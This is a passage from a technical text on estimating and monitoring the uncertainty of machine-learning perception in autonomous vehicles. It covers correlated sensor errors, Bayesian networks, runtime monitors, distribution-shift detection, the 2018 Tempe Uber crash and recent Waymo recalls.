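Adding error probabilities is always safe, but multiplying them isn't. Engineers multiply them for redundant systems, which fail only if both channels fail. The table shows how much the result can vary for two channels that are each wrong once in a million outputs.

| How the errors arise | Probability that both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | 10⁻¹² |
| Only in fog, which affects one output in 1,000, but independently of each other there | 10⁻⁹ |
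| 1% of each channel's errors have a cause that disables both | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Always from a cause that disables both | 10⁻⁶ |

In the fog example, neither channel influences the other. Fog occurs in one of every 1,000 outputs. Each channel is wrong in one of every 1,000 foggy outputs, so both are wrong in one of every million foggy outputs. Fog alone makes the probability of a double error 1,000 times the simple product, so even a rare shared cause can contribute more than all other causes combined.

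Nobody can confirm an error probability of 10⁻¹² by driving, because it would take some 29,000 years at ten readings a second. Engineers have to support a claim of independence at this level by examining the design for anything the channels share, such as a lens, a power supply or a set of training images. Tests can still expose strong dependence. If two channels are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, 10,000 readings should contain about one double error, so finding fifty would refute independence.

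Successive frames from one camera pose the same problem, as in Pai's calculation for airport signs. If a network misreads 2% of frames and the errors are independent, the probability of misreading ten frames of a sign in a row is 0.02¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷. If the errors instead all come from a dirty lens that spoils every frame at 2% of signs, that probability is 2%, and waiting for more frames doesn't reduce it.

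### Bayesian networks for conditions and components

A Bayesian network can include the shared cause in the calculation. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table with its probability for every combination of its direct causes. In the fog example, the weather w has arrows to a camera error and a LiDAR error, so

P(both wrong) = Σ P(w) · P(camera wrong | w) · P(LiDAR wrong | w)

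This gives the average of 10⁻⁹. Once the car detects fog, the same network gives 10⁻⁶, which is the figure the planner needs at that moment.

Developers can use such a network to compare designs before building anything. *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) compares two designs for a system that detects objects, estimates depth and labels the parts of a street scene. In one design, the three tasks share a network that extracts features from the image, so a gap in its training affects all of them. In the other, each task has its own network. When depth estimation was very noisy, the probability of uncertain planning was about 10% lower with separate networks, but at high levels of uncertainty the shared design did better.

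The comparison depends heavily on the tables. Serban and colleagues took most of the entries from tests on street images, but each uncertainty could only be high or low. For the separate networks, the probability that planning is uncertain is 0%, 34%, 66% or 100%, depending only on how many of the three inputs are uncertain. But in a real car, uncertain depth might matter far more than uncertain labels.

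Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, run a network of this kind while the car is moving. Their example is valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at the entrance and the car finds a space by itself. The car must not hit a pedestrian while moving. They start from a fault tree, which traces a hazard such as a collision back to the events that could cause it, and make each event a variable in the network. They connect these events to rain, fog, snow, light, sun angle and speed. Other variables describe how well the training data cover the relevant scenes, how much the detector's output varies under dropout sampling, and how thoroughly developers have tested the detector. During a drive, the software enters the current conditions and the network returns a confidence value for the detector.

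When a hazard requires several events at once, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance multiply the events' probabilities. Suppose a person is in the car's path 1% of the time and the detector misses 2% of people. The product is 0.02%. But in a car park, people often step out from between parked cars, where the detector might miss 20% of them. If most dangerous encounters happen this way, the true figure is close to 0.2%. The network can account for this only if "partly hidden" is a variable with arrows to both events. The demonstration in the CARLA simulator shows that confidence values change with the weather, but it doesn't test whether a confidence of, say, 90% corresponds to any particular error rate.

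The platooning study by Arshadizadeh and colleagues reports more of its numbers. A network classifies speed-limit signs for a vehicle that follows another, and SafeML flags unfamiliar images by comparing them with the training images. The Bayesian network combines the sign, the flag, speed, distances and sensor quality into probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the vehicle stops coordinating with the leader and falls back on ordinary adaptive cruise control. The table combines the elevated-risk and high-risk states and omits two milder ones.

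| Situation | Fully safe | Elevated or high risk | Critical ML failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag, speed below the limit that the classifier output | 42% | 28% | 4% |
| No flag, speed above that limit | 10% | 56% | 4% |
| Flag, speed below that limit | 2% | 34% | 54% |
| Flag, speed above that limit | 3% | 40% | 42% |

The flag alone triggers the fallback, even when speed and distance are fine. It also did so in two cases where the classifier was right. Arshadizadeh and colleagues regard such false alarms as harmless, but a platoon that often falls back loses much of its purpose.

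The top row is more troubling because the vehicle acts only on the most probable state. It continues normally when that state has a probability of 42%, although the network gives a 28% probability to states that call for immediate braking or other strong action. If the 28% is meant literally, continuing can't be justified by any sensible weighing of losses. It probably isn't meant literally, but then it is hard to know what the other percentages mean. The study doesn't explain where the conditional probabilities come from.

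*Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of this network that used a graded value instead of a yes-or-no flag. Gautam and colleagues added the variation under dropout sampling to a learned estimate of sensor noise, and used logistic regression to convert the sum into a probability that the sign's class is correct. When they entered the speed limit and the detections as certain, the network assigned 100% to a single state in each of four test cases. The network therefore behaves like ordinary rules when its inputs are certain, and any spread in the result comes from uncertainty in those inputs. They generated the data for everything except the sign artificially, so the tests check the network's logic but not the car's performance.

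### What the tables take for granted

When designers leave out an arrow between two errors in a Bayesian network, they assume that the errors are independent once their listed causes are known. If they include fog but forget dirt on a shared window, the network will underestimate how often both errors occur together, just as multiplying the individual error probabilities would.

The other concerns the numbers. The valet-parking study divides vehicle lighting into two levels, ambient light into five, rain into three, fog into five, snow into three and speed into three. One table for every combination would have

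2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 rows

The 0.2% bound for dry weather in Mannheim is based on 4,600 error-free readings. If every row of the table needed that many, engineers would have to collect about 6.2 million readings in total. Developers can shrink the table with intermediate variables such as "visibility", but they must assume that rain and fog matter only through their effect on visibility and not, for instance, through reflections on a wet floor.

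Experts often supply the first values. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start with expert estimates and let developers refine the tables using simulation. An expert may know that fog makes detection worse without knowing whether the miss rate rises to 5% or 15%. This uncertainty carries over to the final figure, even if the network outputs it to four decimal places.

Designers may also count the same evidence twice. Fog usually makes a detector's output vary more under dropout sampling. If the designers treat fog and this variation as separate reasons for doubt, the network may overestimate the chance of error in fog. They can avoid this by measuring the error rate for each combination of fog and variation, which again takes more data.

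### Following a situation over time

A basic Bayesian network describes one moment. A hidden Markov model extends it to a sequence by assuming that the true situation changes from step to step with certain probabilities and that each observation depends only on the situation at that step. Skurka, Junges and colleagues build monitors from such models in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026). They give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value, learn the ranges from simulated runs, and compare the highest risk that any model within the ranges would give with a single alarm limit.

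One of their examples is an aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles nearby. Suppose a stationary truck has a 1–3% chance per second of starting towards the runway. A camera reports movement for 90% of moving trucks and, wrongly, for 5% of stationary ones. After one report of movement, Bayes' rule gives a probability between 15% and 36% that the truck is moving. A second report raises this to between 78% and 92%. A cautious monitor uses the upper bounds, so with a limit of 50% the aircraft would abort the landing after the second report.

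Skurka and colleagues prove that the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same observations, provided the true system lies within the learned ranges. But the jump from 36% to 92% assumes that the camera's errors are independent from one second to the next. If the camera mistakes a reflection for a moving truck, it will probably do so again a second later. To account for this, the designers would have to include the reflection in the hidden situation, which they can only do if they have thought of it.

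### The time-series wrapper

Groß and colleagues avoid modelling such causes one by one. Their time-series wrapper, published in 2023, measures how often a combined reading is wrong and learns which patterns in the sequence go with errors. It works on a series of camera images of the same traffic sign:

1. A neural network classifies each image, and a basic uncertainty wrapper estimates the uncertainty from conditions such as rain or darkness.
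2. A buffer stores the classes and estimates until a tracker reports a new sign.
3. The class with the most votes so far becomes the combined reading. In a tie, the most recent of the leading classes wins.
4. A second decision tree estimates the uncertainty of the combined reading, using the current conditions and four properties of the series.

Suppose the network outputs 50, 50, 80 and 50, with uncertainties of 2%, 2%, 5% and 2%. The combined reading is 50. The four properties are the share of readings that agree with it (3/4), the length of the series (4), the number of different classes (2), and the sum of the certainties of the agreeing readings (3 × 0.98 = 2.94). The tree then returns the bound for cases with similar values.

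Simpler rules combine the four uncertainties directly. Multiplying them gives 0.00004%, taking the smallest gives 2%, and taking the largest gives 5%. The product is too low if rain or dirt affects every frame. Multiplying by the 5% for the dissenting "80" also lowers the result, although disagreement should raise the uncertainty.

Groß and colleagues tested this on 1,307 series of German traffic signs, each with about 30 images of a sign as a car approaches. They added nine kinds of artificial defect, including rain, darkness, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, in combinations drawn from weather records and real street locations. The evaluation used stretches of ten images. Single readings were wrong in 7.89% of cases and combined readings in 5.57%. Voting did not reduce errors in the first two images, because two readings that disagree are tied, but the error rate had fallen to 3.69% by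 the tenth image. Part of that fall occurs because the sign appears larger as the car approaches, which also makes single readings more accurate.

The table compares the estimates. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Reading | Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Basic wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Majority vote | Basic wrapper, current image only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
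| Majority vote | Product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Majority vote | Smallest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Majority vote | Largest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Majority vote | Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

Multiplication has a slightly better Brier score than using the current image alone, but its overconfidence is more than 100 times as high. A designer who chose it by Brier score alone would greatly underestimate the car's uncertainty. Using the largest uncertainty estimate is safe but so cautious that it cancels much of the benefit of voting.

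The time-series wrapper is clearly the best of the six. It could assign its lowest uncertainty, 0.72%, to 65.9% of the cases at 99.9% confidence. The basic wrapper's lowest uncertainty was more than twice as high, and the time-series wrapper assigned its own lowest value to almost twice the share of cases. Most of the improvement comes from adding the share of agreeing readings, which alone gave a Brier score of 0.0370. Adding the sum of certainties as well lowered the score to 0.0356, and the length of the series and the number of classes didn't improve it further.

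The 99.9% guarantee has the same weakness as the one for blood cells, because the calibration data aren't fully independent. The researchers reused each of only 392 original series with 28 different sets of defects, and 392 flawless series alone would support a bound of only about 1.7%. The researchers also knew which images belonged to the same sign and assumed that the car was inside its intended scope. On the road, a tracker has to decide which images belong to the same sign, and if it wrongly reports a new sign, the buffer loses its history.

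### The collision in Tempe

An accident shows what can happen when a system discards its history. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Using the car's data, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determined that the car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) and that its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

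| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Neighbouring lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
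| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a lane would follow that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions. The sensors tracked the woman across the road for more than five seconds, but each change of class left the software without the positions that showed her sideways movement. Her class was uncertain throughout, and this led the software to discard much less uncertain information about her movement.

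NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. According to the report, the system failed to predict her path because its classification of her kept changing.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared false alarms, and after that only sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 metres away. Within the software's braking limits (7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³), it would have needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes, so a correct prediction at that point would have left ample room.

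Carrying the uncertainty forward could have led to such a prediction. Suppose the perception software had passed on a 50% probability of a vehicle, 30% of a bicycle and 20% of a pedestrian, and that these would enter the car's lane with probabilities of 2%, 10% and 60%. The total is

0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%

whereas a planner that accepts only the most likely class would work with 2%. These figures are invented, and the sum helps only if the designers have considered that pedestrians cross in the middle of a block. The repeated changes of class were a warning in themselves. The time-series wrapper treats disagreement between successive readings as a reason for higher uncertainty, and a handler could have responded to it by slowing the car well before the last second.

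The crash had other causes besides unstable classification. The operator, whose job was to intervene, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down until about a second before the crash. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked how operators behaved, and the NTSB criticised the company's safety culture. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also inactive because it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

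Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second suppression. The NTSB reports that when Uber ran its own simulation with the sensor data, a September 2018 version of the software classified the woman correctly about 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because that version contained many other changes, including better classification, we can't tell from this result how much the retained positions contributed.

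## Keeping the estimates valid after deployment

An uncertainty estimate reflects the conditions in which engineers collected their test data. It can become wrong on the road if the conditions are new, the mix of situations changes, someone updates the model, or a sensor misreports the situation. The system may not show any sign of this, because the wrapper keeps looking up the same estimates.

### How a correct estimate becomes wrong

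Suppose a manufacturer retrains the sign reader and compares the old and new versions. The table gives invented results for 10,000 readings.

| Weather | Readings | Errors before the update | Errors after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8,500 | 17 (0.2%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Rain | 1,400 | 21 (1.5%) | 14 (1.0%) |
| Fog | 100 | 5 (5%) | 15 (15%) |
| All | 10,000 | 43 (0.43%) | 39 (0.39%) |

The average has improved and would meet a limit of 0.5%. But the network now misreads three times as many signs in fog, so a wrapper that still uses the old bound for fog will understate the danger.

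The average error rate can also change while the network stays the same. If the manufacturer sells cars with the old version on a foggy coast, where 1,000 of 10,000 readings are in fog and 7,600 in dry weather, the error rate doubles to 0.86%. A wrapper with a separate bound for each kind of weather still works there, because each bound is still correct. It doesn't account for changes within one kind of weather, such as fog that is denser on the coast than in the test data.

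A faulty context sensor is harder to notice. Suppose the rain sensor ages and reports "dry" for one in ten readings taken in rain. The wrapper gives those readings the bound for dry weather, although the old network misreads 1.5% of them. The error rate among all readings treated as dry rises only from 0.20% to 0.22%, so checking that group would hardly reveal the fault. If the sensor had been this unreliable from the start, the calibration data would have contained the same mistakes, and the bound would have allowed for them on average.

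### SafeML and the distribution of recent inputs

A car doesn't know the right answers, so it can't observe its network's error rate, but it can observe the network's inputs. SafeML, the method behind the warning flag in Arshadizadeh and colleagues' platoon, compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. For each feature of the input, such as brightness, it uses the cumulative distribution F(x), which is the share of values no greater than x. If 10% of the training images have a brightness of 60 or less but 55% of the recent images do, the two distributions differ by 0.45 at that point. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference at any point:

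D = max |F_recent(x) − F_training(x)|

The Wasserstein distance measures the area between the two curves instead, so it also reflects how far the values have moved.

Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, extended SafeML to images. Their procedure has four steps:

1. During development, engineers store the distributions of the training data for each class.
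2. On the road, a buffer collects inputs. The network's own outputs sort them into classes, because there are no labels.
3. The software calculates the distances and discards any that could easily be due to chance.
4. If the buffer is close enough to the training data, the system accepts the outputs. If it is slightly too far away, the system collects more data or consults the map or nearby vehicles. If it is much too far away, a person takes over, in the car or remotely.

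They tried this on German traffic signs with a network that classified 98% of test images correctly. It misread 15 of 450 images of the 60 km/h sign, and the misread images differed from the training images mostly in the middle, where the sign is. For five classes, the researchers also used the distances to estimate the network's accuracy. The Wasserstein estimate was closest to the true accuracy in three of the five. One of the other estimates was a lower bound at 99.99% confidence, like the one in an uncertainty wrapper. Closeness is an unfair test for such a bound, which is supposed to stay below the true accuracy, because an estimate slightly above the true accuracy can be closer but is less safe.

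In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) propose ways to set the method's buffer size and threshold. They calculate how many samples a statistical test needs to detect a difference of the expected size, and take the first threshold from the distances of misclassified test data. In the CARLA simulator, with classifiers that recognised a car's driving style, the calculation gave 91 samples, which they raised to 120, or four seconds of driving. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was three to four times as large for wrong outputs as for correct ones.

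Their alarm test was easier than real driving because they counted a batch of 120 outputs as correct if at least 80% were right and as wrong only if all were wrong, and left out the batches in between. Even so, the balance between detections and false alarms was much worse for the dangerous driving style than for the moderate one. On traffic signs, a suitable threshold completely separated right outputs from wrong ones. However, the original network had made too few errors for a test, so the researchers had removed one class from its training, and most of the errors were on images of that class.

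On the road, wrong outputs are mixed with correct ones. If the sign reader's error rate rises from 0.2% to 2%, a buffer of 120 readings contains about two errors. The extra errors can change D by at most 0.018, while chance alone produces distances above 0.12 in one buffer out of 20. SafeML can therefore detect such a rise only if its cause, such as fog, also changes the images that the network still reads correctly. Also, 120 frames of one street resemble each other and may differ from the varied training data even when nothing is wrong.

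### Why a shift doesn't give an error rate

Guan and Zhou (2026) show how loosely the two are connected in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*. They tested a tumour classifier on tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those at three reference hospitals. They measured performance as the probability that the model ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one.

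| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance, relative to normal variation | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to normal variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in performance | −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

The classifier failed badly at the first hospital and did slightly better than before at the second, although by one measure the second hospital's images had shifted twice as far. Such a distance measures how much the images have changed, not whether the change affects anything the model relies on. The model's confidence was a better guide here, because its scores collapsed towards 50% at the first hospital. Confidence wouldn't help with a network that is confidently wrong.

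The reverse can happen too. If a country changed its speed limits from kilometres to miles per hour without changing how its signs look, the sign reader's inputs would stay the same but its outputs would become wrong.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that a loss of performance cannot be measured without labels unless one makes further assumptions. One such assumption is that several models disagree more often on inputs they get wrong. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses this assumption to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts, and states that the assumption holds only for certain kinds of change.

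Another assumption is that engineers know what caused the shift. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce the shift in older data with known labels and test the model on the result. Suppose a car's camera suddenly records many more dark images. If the cause is winter, engineers can give more weight to labelled images taken at dusk. If the cause is a fault in the camera's exposure, they should darken labelled daytime images instead, and the error rate may be quite different. In tests with simulated faults, separating changes in the world from faults in the data generally improved the estimates.

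### CUBICS: a separate estimate for each situation

Where engineers do have labels, they can count errors directly. CUBICS, the method by Herd and colleagues whose notation of belief, disbelief and uncertainty appeared earlier, keeps a separate count for each situation. Engineers choose context dimensions such as rain, wind and time of day, and every combination of their values is one situation. They assume that the failure rate within a situation is roughly constant. For r successes and s failures, the expected probability of success is

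E = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

where a is the prior, the probability that engineers assume before they have any data. The prior counts as much as two observations. CUBICS also combines the situations into an overall figure, weighted by how often each occurs.

Herd and colleagues first checked the method on simulated data. They gave eight situations known failure rates, started with no evidence, and ran 5,000 cycles. The estimates approached the true rates and remained less certain in rare situations than in common ones. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

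Their second test, mentioned earlier, used an object detector and American driving images from the BDD100K dataset. The table gives the numbers of people found and missed, and the expected detection rate for three priors. The last row is about trucks. Some of the values for unusual priors come from applying the formula to the published counts.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
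|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, all images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| People, clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| People, rainy night | 218 | 157 | 57.9% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| People, fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 21.7% | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| Trucks, fog at night | 0 | 1 | 6.7% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

With thousands of observations the prior makes no difference, but with one observation it largely determines the result. Herd and colleagues consider this desirable because the assumption is at least explicit. They use the results to recommend that engineers improve the detector where it is clearly bad, and test more where it looks adequate but data are scarce. Oddly, they put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group. The data include only 22 people in those conditions, but if the observations are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs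 from about 8% to 45%, well below the rate on clear days.

The expected failure rate isn't a safe substitute for an upper bound. After 22 successes and no failures, CUBICS with a neutral prior gives an expected failure rate of 4.2%, while the upper bound at 99.99% confidence, calculated as for an uncertainty wrapper, is 34%. Engineers can also derive such a bound from the CUBICS counts.

### When the car misjudges the situation

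The car's situation is often uncertain, so CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the probability of fog is 80% and the detector misses a person, the count of failures in fog rises by 0.8 and the count in clear air by 0.2.

This method gives wrong estimates even with unlimited data. Suppose a car spends half its time in fog, the detector misses 20% of people there and 2% in clear air, and the context sensor always gives an 80% probability to one of the two and is right 80% of the time. The estimated miss rates settle at 14.2% for fog and 7.8% for clear air, because the method splits a miss between fog and clear air in the same proportions as a success, although a miss is itself a sign of fog. By Bayes' rule, when the sensor gives an 80% probability of fog, a miss has a 98% probability of having occurred in fog. Herd and colleagues'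 simulation couldn't reveal this error because the situation was always known.

Herd and colleagues tested what happens when observations are assigned to the wrong situation by moving up to half of the clear-day observations into fog at dawn or snow at night. The estimates for bad weather became too optimistic, especially in fog, which had few observations of its own. They conclude that such mistakes gradually make CUBICS resemble a single average, without making it overconfident.

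This seems wrong given the counts in the table. If just 1% of the clear-day observations, about 42, are wrongly placed in the fog group, the expected detection rate there rises from 25% to 51%. Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty grows as misplaced evidence accumulates, but the uncertainty given by their formula, 2/(r + s + 2), falls from 0.083 to 0.030. The estimate for fog therefore becomes much too high and appears more certain. Estimates for rare, dangerous situations are the most vulnerable, because a small share of the observations from a common situation can outnumber all the observations from a rare one.

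### Shadow mode and the missing answers

Engineers can collect field data before a new model influences the vehicle. In shadow mode, the model receives the real inputs and logs its outputs while the existing system keeps driving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places shadow mode after offline tests, simulation and replayed data, and before a limited release. It recommends full deployment only once the developers have tested how they will monitor the model and return to the old version.

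Shadow mode provides the real mix of signs, weather and dirt on the lens. If 1,000 cars each pass 20 signs a day and 1% of readings are in fog, the fleet collects 4,600 foggy readings in 23 days, though many will show the same signs on the same commutes. Shadow mode works less well for a planner than for a sign reader, because if the new planner would have braked and the old one didn't, nobody can observe how traffic would have responded.

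The log contains the model's outputs but not the correct answers. To check its reading of a sign from 80 metres away, the car can compare it with its reading from 10 metres. This catches errors due to distance, but not signs that the network misreads at both distances. The car can also compare its reading with the map, but the map may be out of date. People can label some of the images, but not all of them.

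Labeling only the cases where the network and the map disagree can miss errors, because both may be wrong in the same way. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 10,000 readings, and people find that the network was wrong in 30 of these. If people also check a random 500 of the other 9,940 readings and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate in that group is about 0.6% at 95% confidence, which allows for up to about 60 more errors. Disagreements are therefore an efficient source of training examples, but engineers need a random sample to estimate the error rate.

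Sometimes even a person can't say what the right answer is, such as whether a worn lane marking was visible enough at a given moment. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) evaluate lane-keeping systems in production cars by comparing three signals, any of which may be wrong: the car's display of whether it detects the lane, the confidence of a separate camera system, and the driver's steering. They use a statistical model to estimate the error rates that best explain how often the signals agree. From 39,800 seconds of driving with 13 car models, they estimated that the display reported only 47% of the seconds in which the lane was hard to perceive, while low confidence in the separate camera system identified 80%.

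The lack of warning affected how steadily the car held its lane. When the display reported a detected lane but the other camera had low confidence and the driver wasn't steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two systems agreed.

The calculation assumes that the three signals make errors independently, given the true condition. Both cameras face the same glare, so they probably miss some of the same difficult seconds, which would tend to make both look more accurate than they are. Three yes-or-no signals have eight possible combinations, which give seven independent frequencies. Estimating the model's seven unknowns (two error rates per signal and the share of difficult seconds) uses all seven frequencies, leaving none to test the assumption.

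### What evidence survives an update

A retrained network may make different errors from its predecessor, so the old error counts don't apply to it. But engineers can often reuse the data behind those counts.

| Change | What engineers can reuse | What they have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Labelled images that played no part in the new training | All outputs, error counts and bounds |
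| New camera | The choice of quality factors, and perhaps some converted images | Most images and all counts |
| New rain sensor | Images, labels and the network's outputs | The assignment of readings to weather groups |
| New region | Results for situations that also occur there | Tests on new signs, and the mix of situations |

If the company has stored its field images with their labels, engineers can run a retrained network on them and recount the errors, which may take only hours. They should also check which individual results changed. In the table at the start of this section, the total fell by only four errors, but the new version may have corrected 20 old errors and made 16 new ones, mostly in fog. Once developers add the stored fog images to the training data, they need new fog images for the test.

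Old results could serve as a prior for the new version with much less weight, for example by counting 4,000 old readings as 40. There is no established rule for how much less, and the network may have become worse in exactly the situation where the old results were good. It is safer to run the new version in shadow mode until it has its own counts in the important situations.

The same problem arises more slowly when the world changes but the network doesn't. Suppose a car has 10,000 readings in rain with 100 errors, and the error rate then rises from 1% to 5%. After another 1,000 readings, the error rate over the whole record is still only 1.4%, while the rate over the latest 1,000 is 5%. But 1,000 readings are too few to establish a low bound, because even with no errors the upper bound at 99.99% confidence is 0.9%. Engineers therefore need a long record to show that the error rate is low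 and a short one to notice that it has risen. Herd and colleagues leave the gradual discounting of old evidence to future work.

### Acting on contradictory field data

Engineers should decide before deployment what result would refute an estimate, for instance more than 30 errors in 1,000 independent readings when the bound on the error rate is 1.7%. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each daily check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 30%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a way to track a model's running risk while limiting the probability of a false alarm during continued monitoring.

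In a car with an uncertainty wrapper, the manufacturer can start by simply setting the bound for the affected situation to 100%, which makes the car fall back on the map or a lower speed there. The supplier of the network then has to find the cause and supply a new bound, and the manufacturer has to reconsider whether the whole car is still safe enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that after a shift, the description of the operational design domain and the safety documents also need updating.

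Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026 after at least 13 incidents in which they drove onto closed highways, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). That suggests a perception error, although the press reports don't make clear whether the cars failed to detect the signs and barriers or detected them and planned badly.

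Waymo had already restricted freeway driving the month before, and it informed the regulators before filing the recall. It kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a fix, in effect removing freeway driving from the operational design domain until it had better evidence. Authorities can also force such a step. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in an incident database, reports that California's motor vehicle department barred the robotaxis from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

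Thirteen incidents don't give an error rate, because nobody has published how many closed ramps the cars passed correctly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, says that all the recalled cars have the defect, which means that they all run the same software, not that they fail at every closure.

A month earlier, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over a different kind of failure, in how they responded to a hazard they had detected. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports, citing NHTSA, that on faster roads the robotaxis could detect standing water and slow down but still fail to stop. A better estimate of the perception error would not have prevented this. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather on 20 April, the day of the first incident, and began the recall four days later.

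The company could react this quickly because it owns and operates the whole fleet. A manufacturer that has sold its cars to private owners may have to notify them and wait for them to install an update. It also sees less of what goes wrong, unless the cars send data back.
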